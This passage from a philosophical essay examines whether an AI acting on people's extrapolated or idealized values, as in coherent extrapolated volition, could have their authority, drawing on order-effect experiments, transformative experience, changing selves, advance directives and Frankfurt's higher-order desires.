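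These results suggest that a little care and training don't make order irrelevant. They are much weaker evidence about unlimited reflection. The delay lasted seconds, while an extrapolated philosopher might have centuries to reread the cases in every order, learn about order effects and try to correct for them. The experiments measure something like the first two steps in the toy case, so we can't infer from them whether the gap would close with further thought, as it does when the argument pulls everyone towards 0.7, or keep growing.

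There is some reason to worry that the effect of order would grow, because people use principles to judge new cases. A philosopher who accepts the doctrine of double effect may read later cases in a way that confirms it. But an average difference between two groups can hide a lot of stability in individual answers. Joanna Demaree-Cotton's *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (2016) reanalysed studies of how wording and order affect moral judgements, and concluded that moral intuitions were much more reliable than these effects suggest, because most people would have given the same answer either way.

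### Growing up together in parallel worlds

CEV extrapolates people who have "grown up farther together", so they would also influence one another. Yudkowsky admits that social interaction is probably intractable to predict in the real world, but thinks individual volition is no easier. He relies on measuring the spread of possible outcomes. He also suggests that the extrapolation might leave out some social influences, such as a search for the most appealing trash-talk television.

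In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts invited 14,341 people to a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. They randomly assigned some participants to choose without seeing what others had done, and the rest to one of eight separate "worlds", where they could see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds began with the same songs and no downloads, so each was a separate run of the same social process.

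Different songs became hits in different worlds. "Lockdown" by the band 52metro ranked 26th among the listeners who chose independently, but first in one of the social worlds and 40th in another. When the experimenters made popularity more conspicuous by listing the songs in order of downloads, success became more unequal and harder to predict. Still, the songs that the independent listeners liked best rarely did badly, and the ones they liked least rarely did well.

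Downloading a song takes much less thought than deciding how to treat strangers, and nobody in the experiment tried to reach a considered judgement about music. *Opinion Cascades and the Unpredictability of Partisan Polarization* (2019), by Michael Macy and colleagues, reports two later experiments on political questions, with 4,581 participants in total. The researchers assigned American Democrats and Republicans to parallel worlds and asked them about issues on which the parties had no established positions. Some participants could see which party's supporters had so far been more favourable to each position. Early participants' answers set off cascades, so Democrats in one world could end up supporting a position that Republicans supported in another. Someone who saw only one of those worlds might easily have attributed the result to the parties' deepest values.

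This is close to the Pólya urn, and it shows how a society could become confident and united around a view it would have rejected if a few people had spoken in a different order. But the experiment used new issues because people had no settled opinions about them, so it doesn't show that chance could just as easily have reversed the participants' views about murder.

There is also evidence that early accidents can wear off. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) inverted the songs' popularity for some of the 12,207 participants in another music market, so that the least popular songs appeared to be hits. For most songs, the false popularity started to become real, but the very best songs recovered over time. If moral views behave like this, reflection might correct mistakes on questions where one answer is much better supported than the others, and leave people permanently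 divided over closer questions.

### Whether the paths meet again

Defenders of extrapolation can hope that all reasonable paths of learning and reflection eventually lead to much the same values, and Carlsmith takes this hope seriously. Perhaps the order in which a self read, experienced and reflected doesn't matter once it really understands everything, provided it avoided obvious missteps.

But Carlsmith also gives a reason for doubt. He notes that in the tradition of David Hume, facts alone can't determine what someone should want for its own sake, or settle a conflict between two such wants. If that is right, learning all the facts wouldn't change it. Someone torn between loyalty to friends and fairness to strangers could know every consequence of favouring either and still be torn.

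Philosophers often say that such a person should look for reflective equilibrium, a stable balance between general principles and judgements about particular cases. But people can strike that balance in different ways. When a simple, elegant principle conflicts with a judgement that seems obviously right, one person may give up the judgement and another the principle. In science, people can defend a preference for simple theories by showing that it has helped them find the truth. Carlsmith asks why anyone who thinks there are no independent moral truths should prefer simple theories in ethics too.

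In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, James Fishkin and colleagues (2021) reported on more than 500 American voters who spent a long weekend discussing policy in small groups. Republicans and Democrats ended up closer together on most of the proposals that had divided the parties most sharply. However, they had all read the same briefing materials and attended the same event, so the result doesn't show whether they would also have moved closer if they had learned and reflected in different orders. To find out, researchers would have to run several such events with the same materials in different orders and compare the groups' conclusions.

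The best evidence for convergence would come from introducing people to the same arguments and experiences in random orders, then following them for years. If the differences between the groups kept shrinking as people learned and thought more, that would be a reason to expect extrapolated selves to converge too, though the case for expecting this would be much weaker if the differences stayed the same or grew.

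Even complete convergence wouldn't prove that the final self represents the original person's values. Carlsmith imagines an idea so infectious that it takes over every version of him on the way to full information, whatever they do to avoid it, but is still in some sense wrong. A drug that produced the same craving in everybody would also make people converge. Convergence shows that the order didn't determine the result, but something that overpowered the person's values might have.

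### Agreement on less, and leaving the rest open

A defender can also settle for partial agreement. Carlsmith's possible selves could all agree that he shouldn't spend his life eating bricks and still disagree about how much to value things he can't understand. Carlsmith adds that a world created by any of them might be better, by his own standards, than the one he would create if he couldn't reflect any further. An extrapolation might be useful even if it leaves many questions unanswered, just as people can say true things with words such as "bald" that have no exact boundary.

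This is a better answer to path dependence than the parliament's compromise. If every reasonable order of learning leads Nora to reject a course of action, she doesn't have to decide which of her idealized selves represents her on that point. The music markets give this some support, since results varied between worlds much more for the middling songs than for the best and worst.

It is less clear how much the extrapolated selves would still agree on. In the toy case, the two men at 0.8 and 0.4 agree that a stranger should count for at least two-fifths as much as a family member. But after going over the argument many times, one gives strangers almost full weight and the other gives them almost none. An AI could test for this by listing the options that a sample of extrapolated selves all reject, then trying more orders and longer periods of reflection. Partial agreement would be a reasonable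 guide if the list stayed much the same, but if it kept getting shorter, the earlier agreement would only have been a result of trying too few orders or too little reflection.

When different orders of learning and reflection do lead to different results, Yudkowsky would have the AI leave options open and wait for humanity to decide. He expects some of humanity's possible futures to depend on choices that people haven't made yet. Waiting lets people make those choices themselves, so the order of events comes from their actual lives. Chance might still decide whether the man in the toy case goes to the camp or hears the argument first. But he would then speak for himself, from his own history, instead of being represented by one of two hypothetical men whom an AI had picked.

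For this to work, the AI must recognize before it acts that different orders would lead to different answers, and people must be able to wait without losing one of the options. An AI that tried two orders and got the same answer from both might act confidently on a question where a third order would have given a different answer. Researchers could test its ability to recognize such questions on a small scale by asking it to predict which ones would divide parallel groups of people, and then running the groups. Whether people can wait depends on the decision. They can leave a valley unsettled for another century, but a woman of 42 who isn't sure whether she wants children can't wait until all her possible selves agree, because waiting may amount to deciding against having them.

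Yudkowsky observes that Fred the hunter-gatherer would probably write different AIs if his education went differently, so the design of the AI may itself depend on the order of learning. An AI that discovered this could postpone choosing its successor, but people would live under the initial dynamic in the meantime. Yudkowsky is willing to accept any of several self-consistent designs, as long as people end up with a Nice Place to Live. That would be enough for Fred if every version of him would be content in any of the worlds the others designed. If some of them would be horrified, the AI couldn't work out which design Fred wanted just from knowing that a version of him had produced each one.

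## Whether people can authorize changes they cannot foresee

Someone might agree in advance to be guided by the idealized self that an extrapolation would produce, even if they can't tell what that self would be like. People often bind themselves before they know the outcome, as when they marry or agree to arbitration. If they could do the same here, the idealized self would be acting with their permission, which would be a good answer to the authority charge. The philosopher L. A. Paul's work on life-changing decisions gives a reason to doubt that such permission could be informed.

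### The vampire's offer

In *Becoming a Vampire*, the first chapter of her book *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul imagines a one-time chance to become a vampire. These vampires drink only animal blood, and all your friends have already joined them. Your friends say that their lives have a purpose they lacked before and that they would never go back, but that no human could understand why.

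People usually make a big personal decision by imagining what living with each option would be like. They judge how good each life would be, account for how likely each outcome is, and choose the option that comes out best. Paul argues that this method fails in two places.

People can't always judge how good a new life would be before they live it. L. A. Paul calls an experience "epistemically transformative" if people can find out what it is like only by having it. Her everyday example is tasting a durian. A tourist who has never tried the fruit can't choose between durian and pineapple by asking which taste she prefers, because she doesn't know how much she would value the durian's. This is worse than the ordinary uncertainty of a gambler, who doesn't know how a coin will land but does know what winning ten pounds would be worth to him.

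Trying durian is still reasonable, since a bad breakfast doesn't matter much. Becoming a vampire would also be "personally transformative", meaning it would change what the person most cares about. A woman who dreads drinking blood may become a vampire who relishes it. Even if she knew exactly how contented the vampire would be, she would still have to decide whether to go by her present dread or her future relish. Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, says that someone who goes through such a change is strictly speaking the same person, so her argument doesn't depend on anybody being replaced.

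Paul's examples of real decisions with both features include whether to have a first child, whether to join the military, and whether to get a cochlear implant as a deaf man who has built much of his life around the Deaf community.

Paul accepts that friends and scientists can provide useful evidence. But the vampires are reporting what vampires like, and a survey of new parents can't show a particular woman what parenthood would be like for her. She could decide from the statistics alone, but Paul thinks she would be setting aside her own point of view on her life. Bloom (2019) discusses this part of the argument in *Arguing with the Vampire*, where he disagrees with the vampire mainly about how much other people's experience should count.

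Paul herself advises choosing according to whether you want to discover who you would become. You can know beforehand whether you want this. But that desire is a better reason for undergoing a change than for obeying someone who has undergone it, because a woman may be curious about who she would become without wanting that person to run her affairs.

### Consent to an idealized self

Suppose Miriam keeps the Sabbath, prays every morning and gives a tenth of her income to her synagogue. An AI that manages her money and her diary offers to stop following her present wishes and instead follow those she would have if she knew the history of her religion thoroughly, had considered every argument for and against the religion, and knew what it was like to live without it. The AI tells her honestly that there is a 90% chance that this extrapolated Miriam would not believe in God. If so, the AI would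 probably book work on Saturdays and send the money elsewhere.

Patients consent to operations without knowing what recovery will feel like. A woman who agrees to a hip replacement wants to walk without pain and expects to still want that afterwards, so she can judge the operation by that aim. Miriam, by contrast, would judge the AI's offer partly by her wish to serve God, which is one of the wishes she would expect to lose. Even if the AI listed every consequence, she would still have to decide whether losing that wish was a harm or a correction.

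If the AI only models the change and Miriam doesn't go through it herself, she keeps her faith and her friends at the synagogue. She can also hear the forecast before anything happens, whereas the vampire's recruit must accept or refuse without one. But her position is worse in another way. Someone who becomes a vampire at least gets to live a life that suits a vampire. If the AI acts on the wishes of the modelled unbeliever, Miriam will still be a believer, but her life will be arranged for someone who doesn't exist.

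Modelling might not avoid the transformation altogether. Yudkowsky admits he has no good idea how an extrapolation could place a value on conscious experiences without having any of its own. He compares the problem to accurately modelling things getting wet without modelling any water. If the AI simulates the unbelieving Miriam in enough detail to learn what her life is like, someone may have lived that life inside the computer. But if it uses an abstract model, on Paul's account nobody has learned what the life is like.

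The abstract model could predict what Miriam would choose after losing her faith, as a geneticist might predict that a man will dislike coriander without tasting any herself. But the prediction would only be a very reliable report of an unbeliever's preferences. Miriam would have the same problem with it as the recruit has with the vampires' reports, because its accuracy doesn't give a believer a reason to follow it.

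### How well people foresee their own changes

People may also agree to an extrapolation because they underestimate how much it would change them. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. In one study, 2,717 participants rated the importance of ten basic values, such as security and pleasure. Some then rated the values as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to ten years later.

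People of every age expected their values to change less over the next decade than people ten years older remembered changing over the last one. Older people remembered less change than younger people did, but they too expected to change less in future. The mistake seemed to affect how much people would pay for things. In a smaller study, participants would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform now.

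Critics have questioned how much of this is an illusion. The comparison is between different people, and for values it relies on memory, so the older participants may have exaggerated how much they had changed. For personality, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson could check people's memories against a survey that had followed a group of adults for about ten years. The remembered changes were close to those the survey had recorded, but the researchers had no such check for values.

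A cautious forecast can also look like an expectation of staying the same. Someone may be sure that she will change but have no idea whether she will come to care more about tradition or less. Her best guess of her future rating would then be her present one, even though she expects that guess to be wrong.

So the evidence that people underestimate how much their values will change is suggestive, and it concerns ordinary decades, which change people much less than an extrapolation might. Miriam has also heard a forecast that most people never get. But she may accept the 90% figure and still picture her unbelieving self as the present Miriam with her Saturdays free. The AI could correct that picture by describing what else would change, such as what she would find funny, whom she would admire and how she would think about her dead parents.

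### Steps small enough to take back

Decades before Paul's book, Ullmann-Margalit argued in *Opting*, an essay for a 1984/85 yearbook, that the usual theory of rational choice fits only medium-sized decisions. She used "opting" to mean making a decision that is likely to transform a person's beliefs and desires and that they can't reverse, while knowing both of these things. The option they rejected also stays with them as something to measure their life against.

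On the usual theory, a rational decision best satisfies a person's desires given her beliefs. Ullmann-Margalit called these beliefs and desires, with the person's ways of organizing them, a "rationality base". When a person opts, she exchanges one base for another, and she can't know beforehand what the new one will be like. She can show that the choice is rational on the base she has now, but her later self will judge it by a different one.

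In a footnote to a later version, *Big Decisions* (2006), Ullmann-Margalit describes a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become as boring as his friends with children. He then had a child, became just as boring, and was happy. The person he became would say he had chosen rightly, but the person he had been would disagree. Ullmann-Margalit asks who is answering, "and on whose behalf?"

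She left open whether anyone can opt reasonably, but suggested a way to avoid opting. A woman unsure about marrying a man might live with him first, and an academic considering a job abroad might go for a term before moving there. Each step is small and reversible, so the person can judge it by values she still has.

Miriam could change herself in a similar way. She might read a critical history of the Bible, talk to people who have left her community, and spend a month without attending services, stopping after each step to decide whether to go on. This is a much better basis for consent than a single question about an unknown future, but Ullmann-Margalit also described how people sometimes drift into a career or a marriage through a series of small decisions, without noticing that they were making a big one. An AI could get Miriam's agreement to the whole change in this way by never mentioning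 anything beyond the next step. To avoid this, it would have to keep reminding her where the steps were expected to lead, and she would have to be able to go back.

Ullmann-Margalit also distinguished opting from conversion. A convert feels she had no alternative and looks back on her old life as wrong or even wicked. If the extrapolated Miriam had lost her faith in this way, she would be a poor judge of whether the believing Miriam's life was worth supporting. Miriam can't learn from the 90% forecast whether she would be reasoned out of her faith or converted from it, and she would want to know which before agreeing to anything.

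### Giving each self a share

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) argues that choices like these can be rational. He treats a person as a group of selves at different times, who may want different things. To compare two options, he averages the utility (a number for how much a self values something) that each self would assign to the life it is living, giving some selves more weight than others.

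In his main example, Aneri is choosing between joining the police and becoming a conservation officer. She now gives the police job a utility of 3 and the conservation job 5. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more and will give that job a utility of 10. If she takes the conservation job, her values won't change. Suppose her present self has weight α, her future self has weight 1 − α, and her past selves have none. The police job scores 3α + 10(1 − α), and the conservation job scores 5. She should join the police if α is less than 5/7, or about 0.71.

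We can use invented numbers to see how the method would treat Miriam if she went through the change herself. Suppose she gives a religious life a utility of 8 both before and after losing her faith, but gives a life without religion a utility of 1 before and 12 after. If α is the weight on her present utilities, leaving scores α + 12(1 − α), which is more than 8 only if α is less than 4/11, or about 0.36. With equal weights, leaving would score 6.5, so by this method she should stay.

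Pettigrew allows people to give a future self less weight the further its values are from their present ones. For example, Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity, but he knows that when he retires he will want to keep the money for his children. If only the strength of desire mattered, a sufficiently greedy future Fernando would always get his way, but on Pettigrew's view he gets less say the greedier he becomes. Giving distant selves less weight also helps with the worry that the most fanatical of a person's possible selves would dominate all the others.

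The calculation comes out very differently when the AI merely models the unbelieving Miriam, because Pettigrew averages the selves who exist in each outcome, and the unbeliever exists in none of them. If the AI fills Miriam's Saturdays with work while she remains a believer, she will dislike it both now and later, so the plan scores badly whatever the weights. Future selves have an obvious claim to a share in decisions because they will live with the consequences. A defender of extrapolation would need some other reason to count an idealized self that is only a forecast.

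The method also requires both selves to measure value on a common scale, as Pettigrew acknowledges. Miriam may believe that abandoning God would be worse than any loss an unbeliever could imagine. She would then refuse to assign leaving a value as high as 1, or perhaps any value at all. Pettigrew's average can handle strong preferences, but if Miriam rejects every exchange rate, she hasn't agreed to the calculation.

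### Being glad afterwards

The AI might try to persuade Miriam by pointing out that she would be glad she had left. Harman (2009), in *“I'll Be Glad I Did It” Reasoning*, examines arguments of this form. They often seem sensible, as when a man decides to go for a run because he'll be glad he went.

Pettigrew adapts a kind of case that Harman discusses. Deborah has a virus. If she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but if she waits three months, there will be no such risk. She knows that if she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has and prefer having had that child to having had any other. So she would be glad she hadn't waited, but she should obviously wait.

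Harman argues that a later preference can be reasonable without giving anyone a reason to act on it now. Deborah would be glad because she loved a particular child, but that child does not exist before she becomes pregnant. Pettigrew finds a different mistake. Deborah relies on how her future self would rank the two outcomes, when she should compare how satisfied she would be in each case. She also leaves out her present wish to avoid the cancer. He concludes that the argument is bad even for the runner, unless the runner adds premises about what he wants now and how he would feel after staying at home.

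On either view, the prediction that Miriam would be glad isn't enough. She would probably also be glad if she kept her faith. If she left, she might be glad because she had married an atheist she loved, but she can't use that love as a reason to leave before she knows him.

Miriam's case does differ from Deborah's in one respect, because an unbelieving Miriam might say she was glad to have found out that her religion was false. If she was right, the discovery would matter a great deal, but the AI could then show the present Miriam the evidence, and her future gladness would add nothing to it. If the AI could offer her only that gladness, and no evidence she could assess, she should be suspicious.

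Changing people's values can also easily make them glad of the change. Pettigrew discusses a test under which a nudge, a design that steers people's choices without forcing them, is legitimate if the people it steered later approve of it. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein objected that some nudges change people's values, so that people approve only because the nudge worked. An extrapolation that ended Miriam's faith would pass the test in the same way.

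### Learning to value something

The responses so far treat a change in values as something that happens to people after they choose. Agnes Callard argued in *Aspiration* (2018) that people often work towards new values gradually. One of her examples is a student who takes a music class because she wants to appreciate classical music. She doesn't yet love it, and she may have to promise herself a treat to stay awake through a symphony. But she also listens because she has some sense that the music is worth loving, though she knows she doesn't yet understand its value well.

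Callard calls reasons like hers "proleptic", meaning that they anticipate a value the person can't yet fully grasp. The student acts partly on something she understands now, such as a good grade or the treat, and partly on the value she hopes to understand later. An ambitious student who only wants to impress her friends already understands her goal, so she isn't aspiring in this sense.

This is a good reply to the claim that nobody can rationally seek a value without already having it. The student doesn't need to know what loving music is like, because she can correct her idea of it as she learns, while the vampire's recruit must decide everything at midnight.

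Miriam, however, doesn't aspire to become an unbeliever. The AI might answer that she aspires to know the truth about God, and that honest inquiry would lead her to lose her faith. She may well have that aspiration, since many religious people think their faith requires it. But she might also describe her aspiration as a deeper trust in God, in which case the extrapolated Miriam has failed at what the present Miriam was trying to do. Callard's account gives authority to changes that continue something a person has begun, so it matters which description is true of Miriam.

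The example of the music student gives less support to a change that an AI only models. She comes to love music by listening, practising and revising her idea of what she is listening for, and her later love of music is her own achievement partly because of this work. If an AI calculated which symphonies she would love after ten years and played them to her on the first day, she would still be bored. The calculation might help her choose what to study, but it wouldn't give her the appreciation she was aspiring to.

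### Judging the future by present values

Yudkowsky's heroin example suggests a different safeguard. He rejects what he calls "direct empathy", in which the AI would give a future addict's cravings equal weight now. He would instead have the AI judge that future by the person's present values.

This removes much of Paul's second difficulty. The human's standard applies throughout, so nobody has to choose between it and the vampire's. The actual person also regains a kind of authority, because the AI would act only on values that person holds.

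The obvious problem is that people's present values may be the ones that need to change. If Miriam's present values count unbelief as a disaster, the AI must treat the loss of her faith as Yudkowsky would treat heroin, however good the arguments that led to it. A slaceholder could protect his views in the same way. Extrapolation could then correct people's mistakes about how to get what they want, but never their mistakes about what to want.

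Yudkowsky's suggestion avoids part of this problem, because present values include wishes about how to change. One of Pettigrew's characters, Giang, values seriousness and thinks joking is a waste of time, but he would like to care a little more about frivolity. He admires the balance his friend Gail has struck between the two and expects to become more like her if they spend time together. His present values therefore favour changing them. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) distinguish wishes about what to prefer, which they call meta-preferences, from wishes about how one's preferences should form. Someone might welcome a change of mind brought about by argument but reject the same change if subliminal messages caused it.

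So Miriam could authorize a kind of change without foreseeing its result. She might say, "If honest study would convince me that God doesn't exist, I want to know, and I want to live accordingly." Her present values would then allow for her loss of faith. It would differ from addiction because she had accepted how it came about, even though she hoped for a different result.

But she might instead regard her doubts as temptations and have promised to remain faithful through them. Or she might think she sees most clearly when praying, and that a calm review of the evidence is the wrong way to find out about God. Franklin and colleagues point out that the usual conditions for idealizing someone, such as full information and time to reflect, are themselves meta-preferences, and that some people feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. They add that a weak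 meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one. If Miriam mildly wishes to be open-minded but is passionately devoted to God, that wish alone doesn't justify an AI in setting her devotion aside.

Judging future changes by a person's present values therefore allows moral growth if she already wants to grow in that way. It does not permit the AI to drop a commitment from her extrapolated values if she wants to keep it no matter what she learns.

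### Margo's directive

Doctors already face cases in which a person tries to bind their later self. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described. She said she enjoyed reading mysteries, though her place in the book seemed to jump around from day to day, and she painted much the same picture over and over. The student thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known.

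Dworkin asked what doctors should do if Margo, years before, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness she developed once she had dementia. If she caught pneumonia, antibiotics would probably let her go on enjoying her life. Dworkin thought the doctors should respect her earlier refusal. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich or a song, from critical interests, which concern what makes a person's life good as a whole. Margo could no longer form a view about her life as a whole, so he thought the doctors should follow her last competent view.

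Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that this would sacrifice a contented woman to concerns that no longer meant anything to her. She also doubted that people who sign such documents know enough about what they are refusing. They may imagine dementia as constant misery, when it might be more like Margo's life. And she thought that many people don't plan their lives as a unified story, and that Dworkin was basing a policy on the outlook of people like himself.

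Dresser's point about ignorance is close to Paul's. A healthy woman can't know what it is like to have dementia, and dementia may change what she cares about. Miriam would face the same problem if she wrote a document telling the AI to follow her extrapolated self, since she has never lived without her faith.

Dworkin's argument that healthy Margo should prevail does not show that the extrapolated Miriam should prevail over the actual one. Healthy Margo's claim rested partly on her being the better judge of her life, but also on her having lived most of it and signed the document. The extrapolated Miriam has far more knowledge and time to reflect than the actual Miriam, but she has not lived any of that life or signed anything. The actual Miriam can also still form a view of her life as a whole, which Dworkin thought Margo could no longer do.

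The present Miriam could still sign an instruction telling the AI to follow her extrapolated wishes and to ignore her if she complained later. But if she did complain, she would be a competent adult who had changed her mind, and the law ordinarily lets such people withdraw their instructions. In England, a patient who has refused a treatment in advance can cancel the refusal as long as she has the capacity to decide. Dworkin's reason for holding Margo to her earlier decision wouldn't apply to Miriam, because Miriam would still be competent.

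Miriam can therefore give an idealized self the sort of authority she gives a solicitor, which she can take back. She doesn't need to foresee everything the solicitor will advise, because she can stop following the advice when it begins to alarm her. An AI that managed only her diary and money could work on these terms. CEV couldn't easily do so, because it would combine everyone's extrapolated wishes to decide how to act on the world they share. If Miriam withdrew her permission, she would still live in the world CEV had helped to shape.

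## By whose standard the person is improved

Miriam feared a change that would take away what she cares about most. Other people would welcome being changed, because they dislike something in themselves. Yudkowsky's Fred, for example, has decided to kill Steve out of hatred, but he hopes to become someone who hates nobody.

### Fred and Steve

Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition because Fred condemns his own hatred and would be horrified by the plan if the hatred faded. Fred's ideal is to become a "celestial being of pure energy". The AI predicts that his wish to be free of hatred will strengthen over the years, even after he learns that such beings are a myth.

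Fred's predicted horror proves little by itself, as with the pill that makes murder seem right. If the AI weakened Fred's conscience instead of his hatred, he might be disgusted that he had ever hesitated. The AI has to use what Fred already condemns in himself to determine which motive to weaken.

Yudkowsky uses "human" for what people are and "humane" for what they, being human, wish they were. He would rather have the AI extrapolate everyone's judgement than have programmers tell it to extrapolate their compassion and ignore their hatred. That instruction would aim at humaneness more directly, but he points out that the programmers would already be using ordinary human judgement to decide that compassion is good and hatred is bad.

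Improving Fred this way is attractive because it doesn't hold him to anyone else's idea of a good man. But the result is pleasant only because his ideal is. Suppose he came from a people who admired revenge, and was ashamed of the pity he sometimes felt for Steve. To him, becoming a better person would mean feeling less pity, so improving him by his own standards would make him more likely to kill.

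### Looking for a standard outside the person

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or logical mistakes. A man who thinks of himself as an altruist learns that it would convert him too. He now thinks the novel would brainwash him, but if he read it, he would believe it had shown him a better way to live. Someone who wants to know what his idealized self would value has to decide whether that self has read the novel.

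Carlsmith considers three kinds of standard for such decisions. The standard could be independent of what the altruist thinks, come from his present views about how to form values, or come from the views he would have after being improved.

One independent standard would reject any influence that could have persuaded people of anything. If a fiery speaker could convince his audience of whatever he liked, they have reason to distrust what he convinced them of. But Carlsmith notes that people become attached to their home towns in much the same way, since they would have loved a different town if they had grown up there. This standard would count against that harmless affection but accept the novel, which may work only because of its content.

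Full information is a more promising standard. In another of Carlsmith's examples, Alfred wants to make his new puppy happy, but aliens have given him a simple robot that feels nothing. If he knew this, he would stop taking it to the park for its benefit. The information helps Alfred by showing him that he isn't achieving his goal.

Carlsmith thinks ideal advisor theories owe much of their appeal to cases like Alfred's, although their defenders usually want to improve people in other ways too. For example, Denny is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano. He already knows that giving the money to the Against Malaria Foundation would probably save several lives. If he imagined those lives more vividly, he would give the money away.

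Denny hasn't got any facts wrong, so a theorist who wants him to imagine the lives more vividly must think vivid imagination makes people better judges. The theorist must also decide what Denny should imagine, because imagining himself at the piano for an hour might have the opposite effect. He could imagine both, but someone who distrusts strong feelings would say he should decide when he is calm. Carlsmith asks why calm judgments should count for more than heated ones, and doubts that facts about the world can settle the question.

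Even full information isn't neutral. Some people care little for the truth and would alter their own minds to protect a comforting illusion if they could. Carlsmith wonders whether idealizing these people should include forcing the facts on them. Most readers will probably say yes, because they value knowing the truth. That is a good value, but they would be imposing it on someone who doesn't share it.

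### Why idealize at all?

Enoch's *Why idealize?* (2005) raised a more basic problem for people who think that nothing is valuable independently of what anyone wants. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to replace a dying watch battery, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, it would be right even with a dying battery, and there would be no such reason to replace the battery. Ideal advisor theorists believe that wishes make things good for a person, much as this watch would determine the time. Enoch asks why they don't simply accept the wishes people already have.

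An obvious answer is that people could then never be wrong. The blog post *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) raises this objection to the view that whatever a person disapproves of is wrong for that person. If holding an attitude made it correct, nobody could make moral progress and reflection would be pointless.

Enoch accepts that idealizing gives more believable results, but he doesn't think this alone justifies it. If theorists start from people's actual wishes and adjust them only because the results look bad, they seem to be checking the results against an independent idea of what is good. He makes an exception for theorists who say ordinary thinking about value is confused and offer their account as a replacement.

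Sobel (2009) replied in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that we can have a reason to idealize without knowing the right answers beforehand. He describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. She wants the marriage she imagines, which isn't the one she would get. If she knew what it would really be like and still wanted it, her wish would be more truly a wish for that marriage. On this account, the information is about what the marriage would be like, which doesn't depend on her wishes. Whether the marriage would be good for her still depends on what she wants.

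Sobel compares this with finding out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. Careful testers would clean her palate between flavours, make sure she was equally hungry for each, and vary the order in case a lingering taste of toothpaste spoiled the first one. They could choose these precautions without knowing which flavour should win. Sobel also doubts that theorists chose full information to get the answers they wanted, because critics often complain that nobody can tell what a fully informed person would want.

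Enoch was not persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. But Sobel's reason for correcting the woman's picture of her marriage is a good one, and it applies equally well to Fred and the diamond, though not to Fred and Steve. Fred may know exactly what killing Steve would be like and still want to do it, in which case more information wouldn't make his wish any more truly a wish for Steve's death. So an AI that leaves the killing out of his volition needs some other reason.

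The reply also works only if people can form an accurate picture of each option. Sobel mentions his earlier doubts about this, using the example of a first kiss. A person who tried every possible first kiss in turn could experience only one of them as someone who had never been kissed.

Dorsey, another philosopher in this dispute, argues that both sides overlook how many different roles idealization can play. He thinks theories that base a person's good on the person's attitudes do need to idealize those attitudes, but not in the way most of their defenders suppose. Fred's two cases support the view that idealization has more than one role. In one case the AI corrects a belief, and in the other it favors one of Fred's motives over another, so a justification for the first kind of change may not justify the second.

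### Using the person's present standards

Yudkowsky justifies leaving out the killing by Fred's own standards. He wants the AI to determine whether Fred wants a particular desire included in his volition before it extrapolates that volition. Fred can therefore exclude his hatred before it influences the result.

That works well when people know what they want to exclude. But people can be conflicted about how to improve as well as about what to do. Carlsmith describes Giovanni, who thinks he must not let a child drown to save an expensive suit. Giovanni also thinks he may buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a child far away, and he sees no morally relevant difference between the two cases. He can't consistently hold all three views, and Carlsmith supposes that he would give up the last. Someone else might be unsure whether to trust his reactions to the two cases or the principle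 that connects them. Telling that person to choose by the best method wouldn't help, just as a committee that can't agree on a voting system can't settle the matter by voting under the best one.

A person may also be wrong about what would improve her. Suppose Ruth believes that she should keep only the feelings that survive a week of calm reflection, and then learns that after such a week she would stop loving her difficult brother. She might reasonably decide that the method is flawed. But if her present view about how to improve is final, she can't make that objection, because the method determines which of her other values count and nothing can count against it. Carlsmith's example of a bad choice is someone who happily agrees to look at whirling pixels that will reprogram him.

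Carlsmith also asks why people's wishes about themselves should have so much power. Fred wants to kill Steve and also wants to be free of hatred. If both are just things Fred wants, it isn't obvious why we should remove the first to satisfy the second.

### Frankfurt and Watson

Harry Frankfurt gave an influential account of such wishes in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Sider's *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* defines a first-order desire as a desire to do something, such as smoke, and a second-order desire as a desire to have a certain first-order desire. A second-order volition is the stronger wish that a particular desire be the one that moves the person to act. A "wanton" has no second-order volitions and doesn't care which of his desires moves him to act.

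Frankfurt contrasted two drug addicts who both want the drug and also want to stop taking it. The unwilling addict wants to act on his desire to stop, and feels defeated when he takes the drug. The wanton addict doesn't side with either desire. Frankfurt thought that by taking sides, the unwilling addict makes the desire to stop more truly his own. Fred could likewise say that he feels hatred but is against it.

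These distinctions affect how much of Fred an AI should change. In discussing Frankfurt, Greenspan points out that a smoker who doesn't want her craving to move her to smoke may not mind having the craving. Similarly, a man whose brother was murdered might want never to act on his hatred of the murderer, but want to keep hating him out of loyalty to his brother. An AI that removed the hatred would go further than he wished. Yudkowsky's Fred hopes not to hate anyone, so he has given an AI permission to change more.

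Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objected that Frankfurt hadn't explained why second-order volitions should have this authority. These volitions are themselves desires, and a person might not care which of them prevails. If Fred needs a third-order desire to give his second-order desire authority, he needs a fourth to support the third, and so on. According to Sobel, Michael Smith later raised a similar difficulty, arguing that anyone who bases reasons on desires in Hume's way has no grounds for preferring a second-order desire to whichever desire is strongest.

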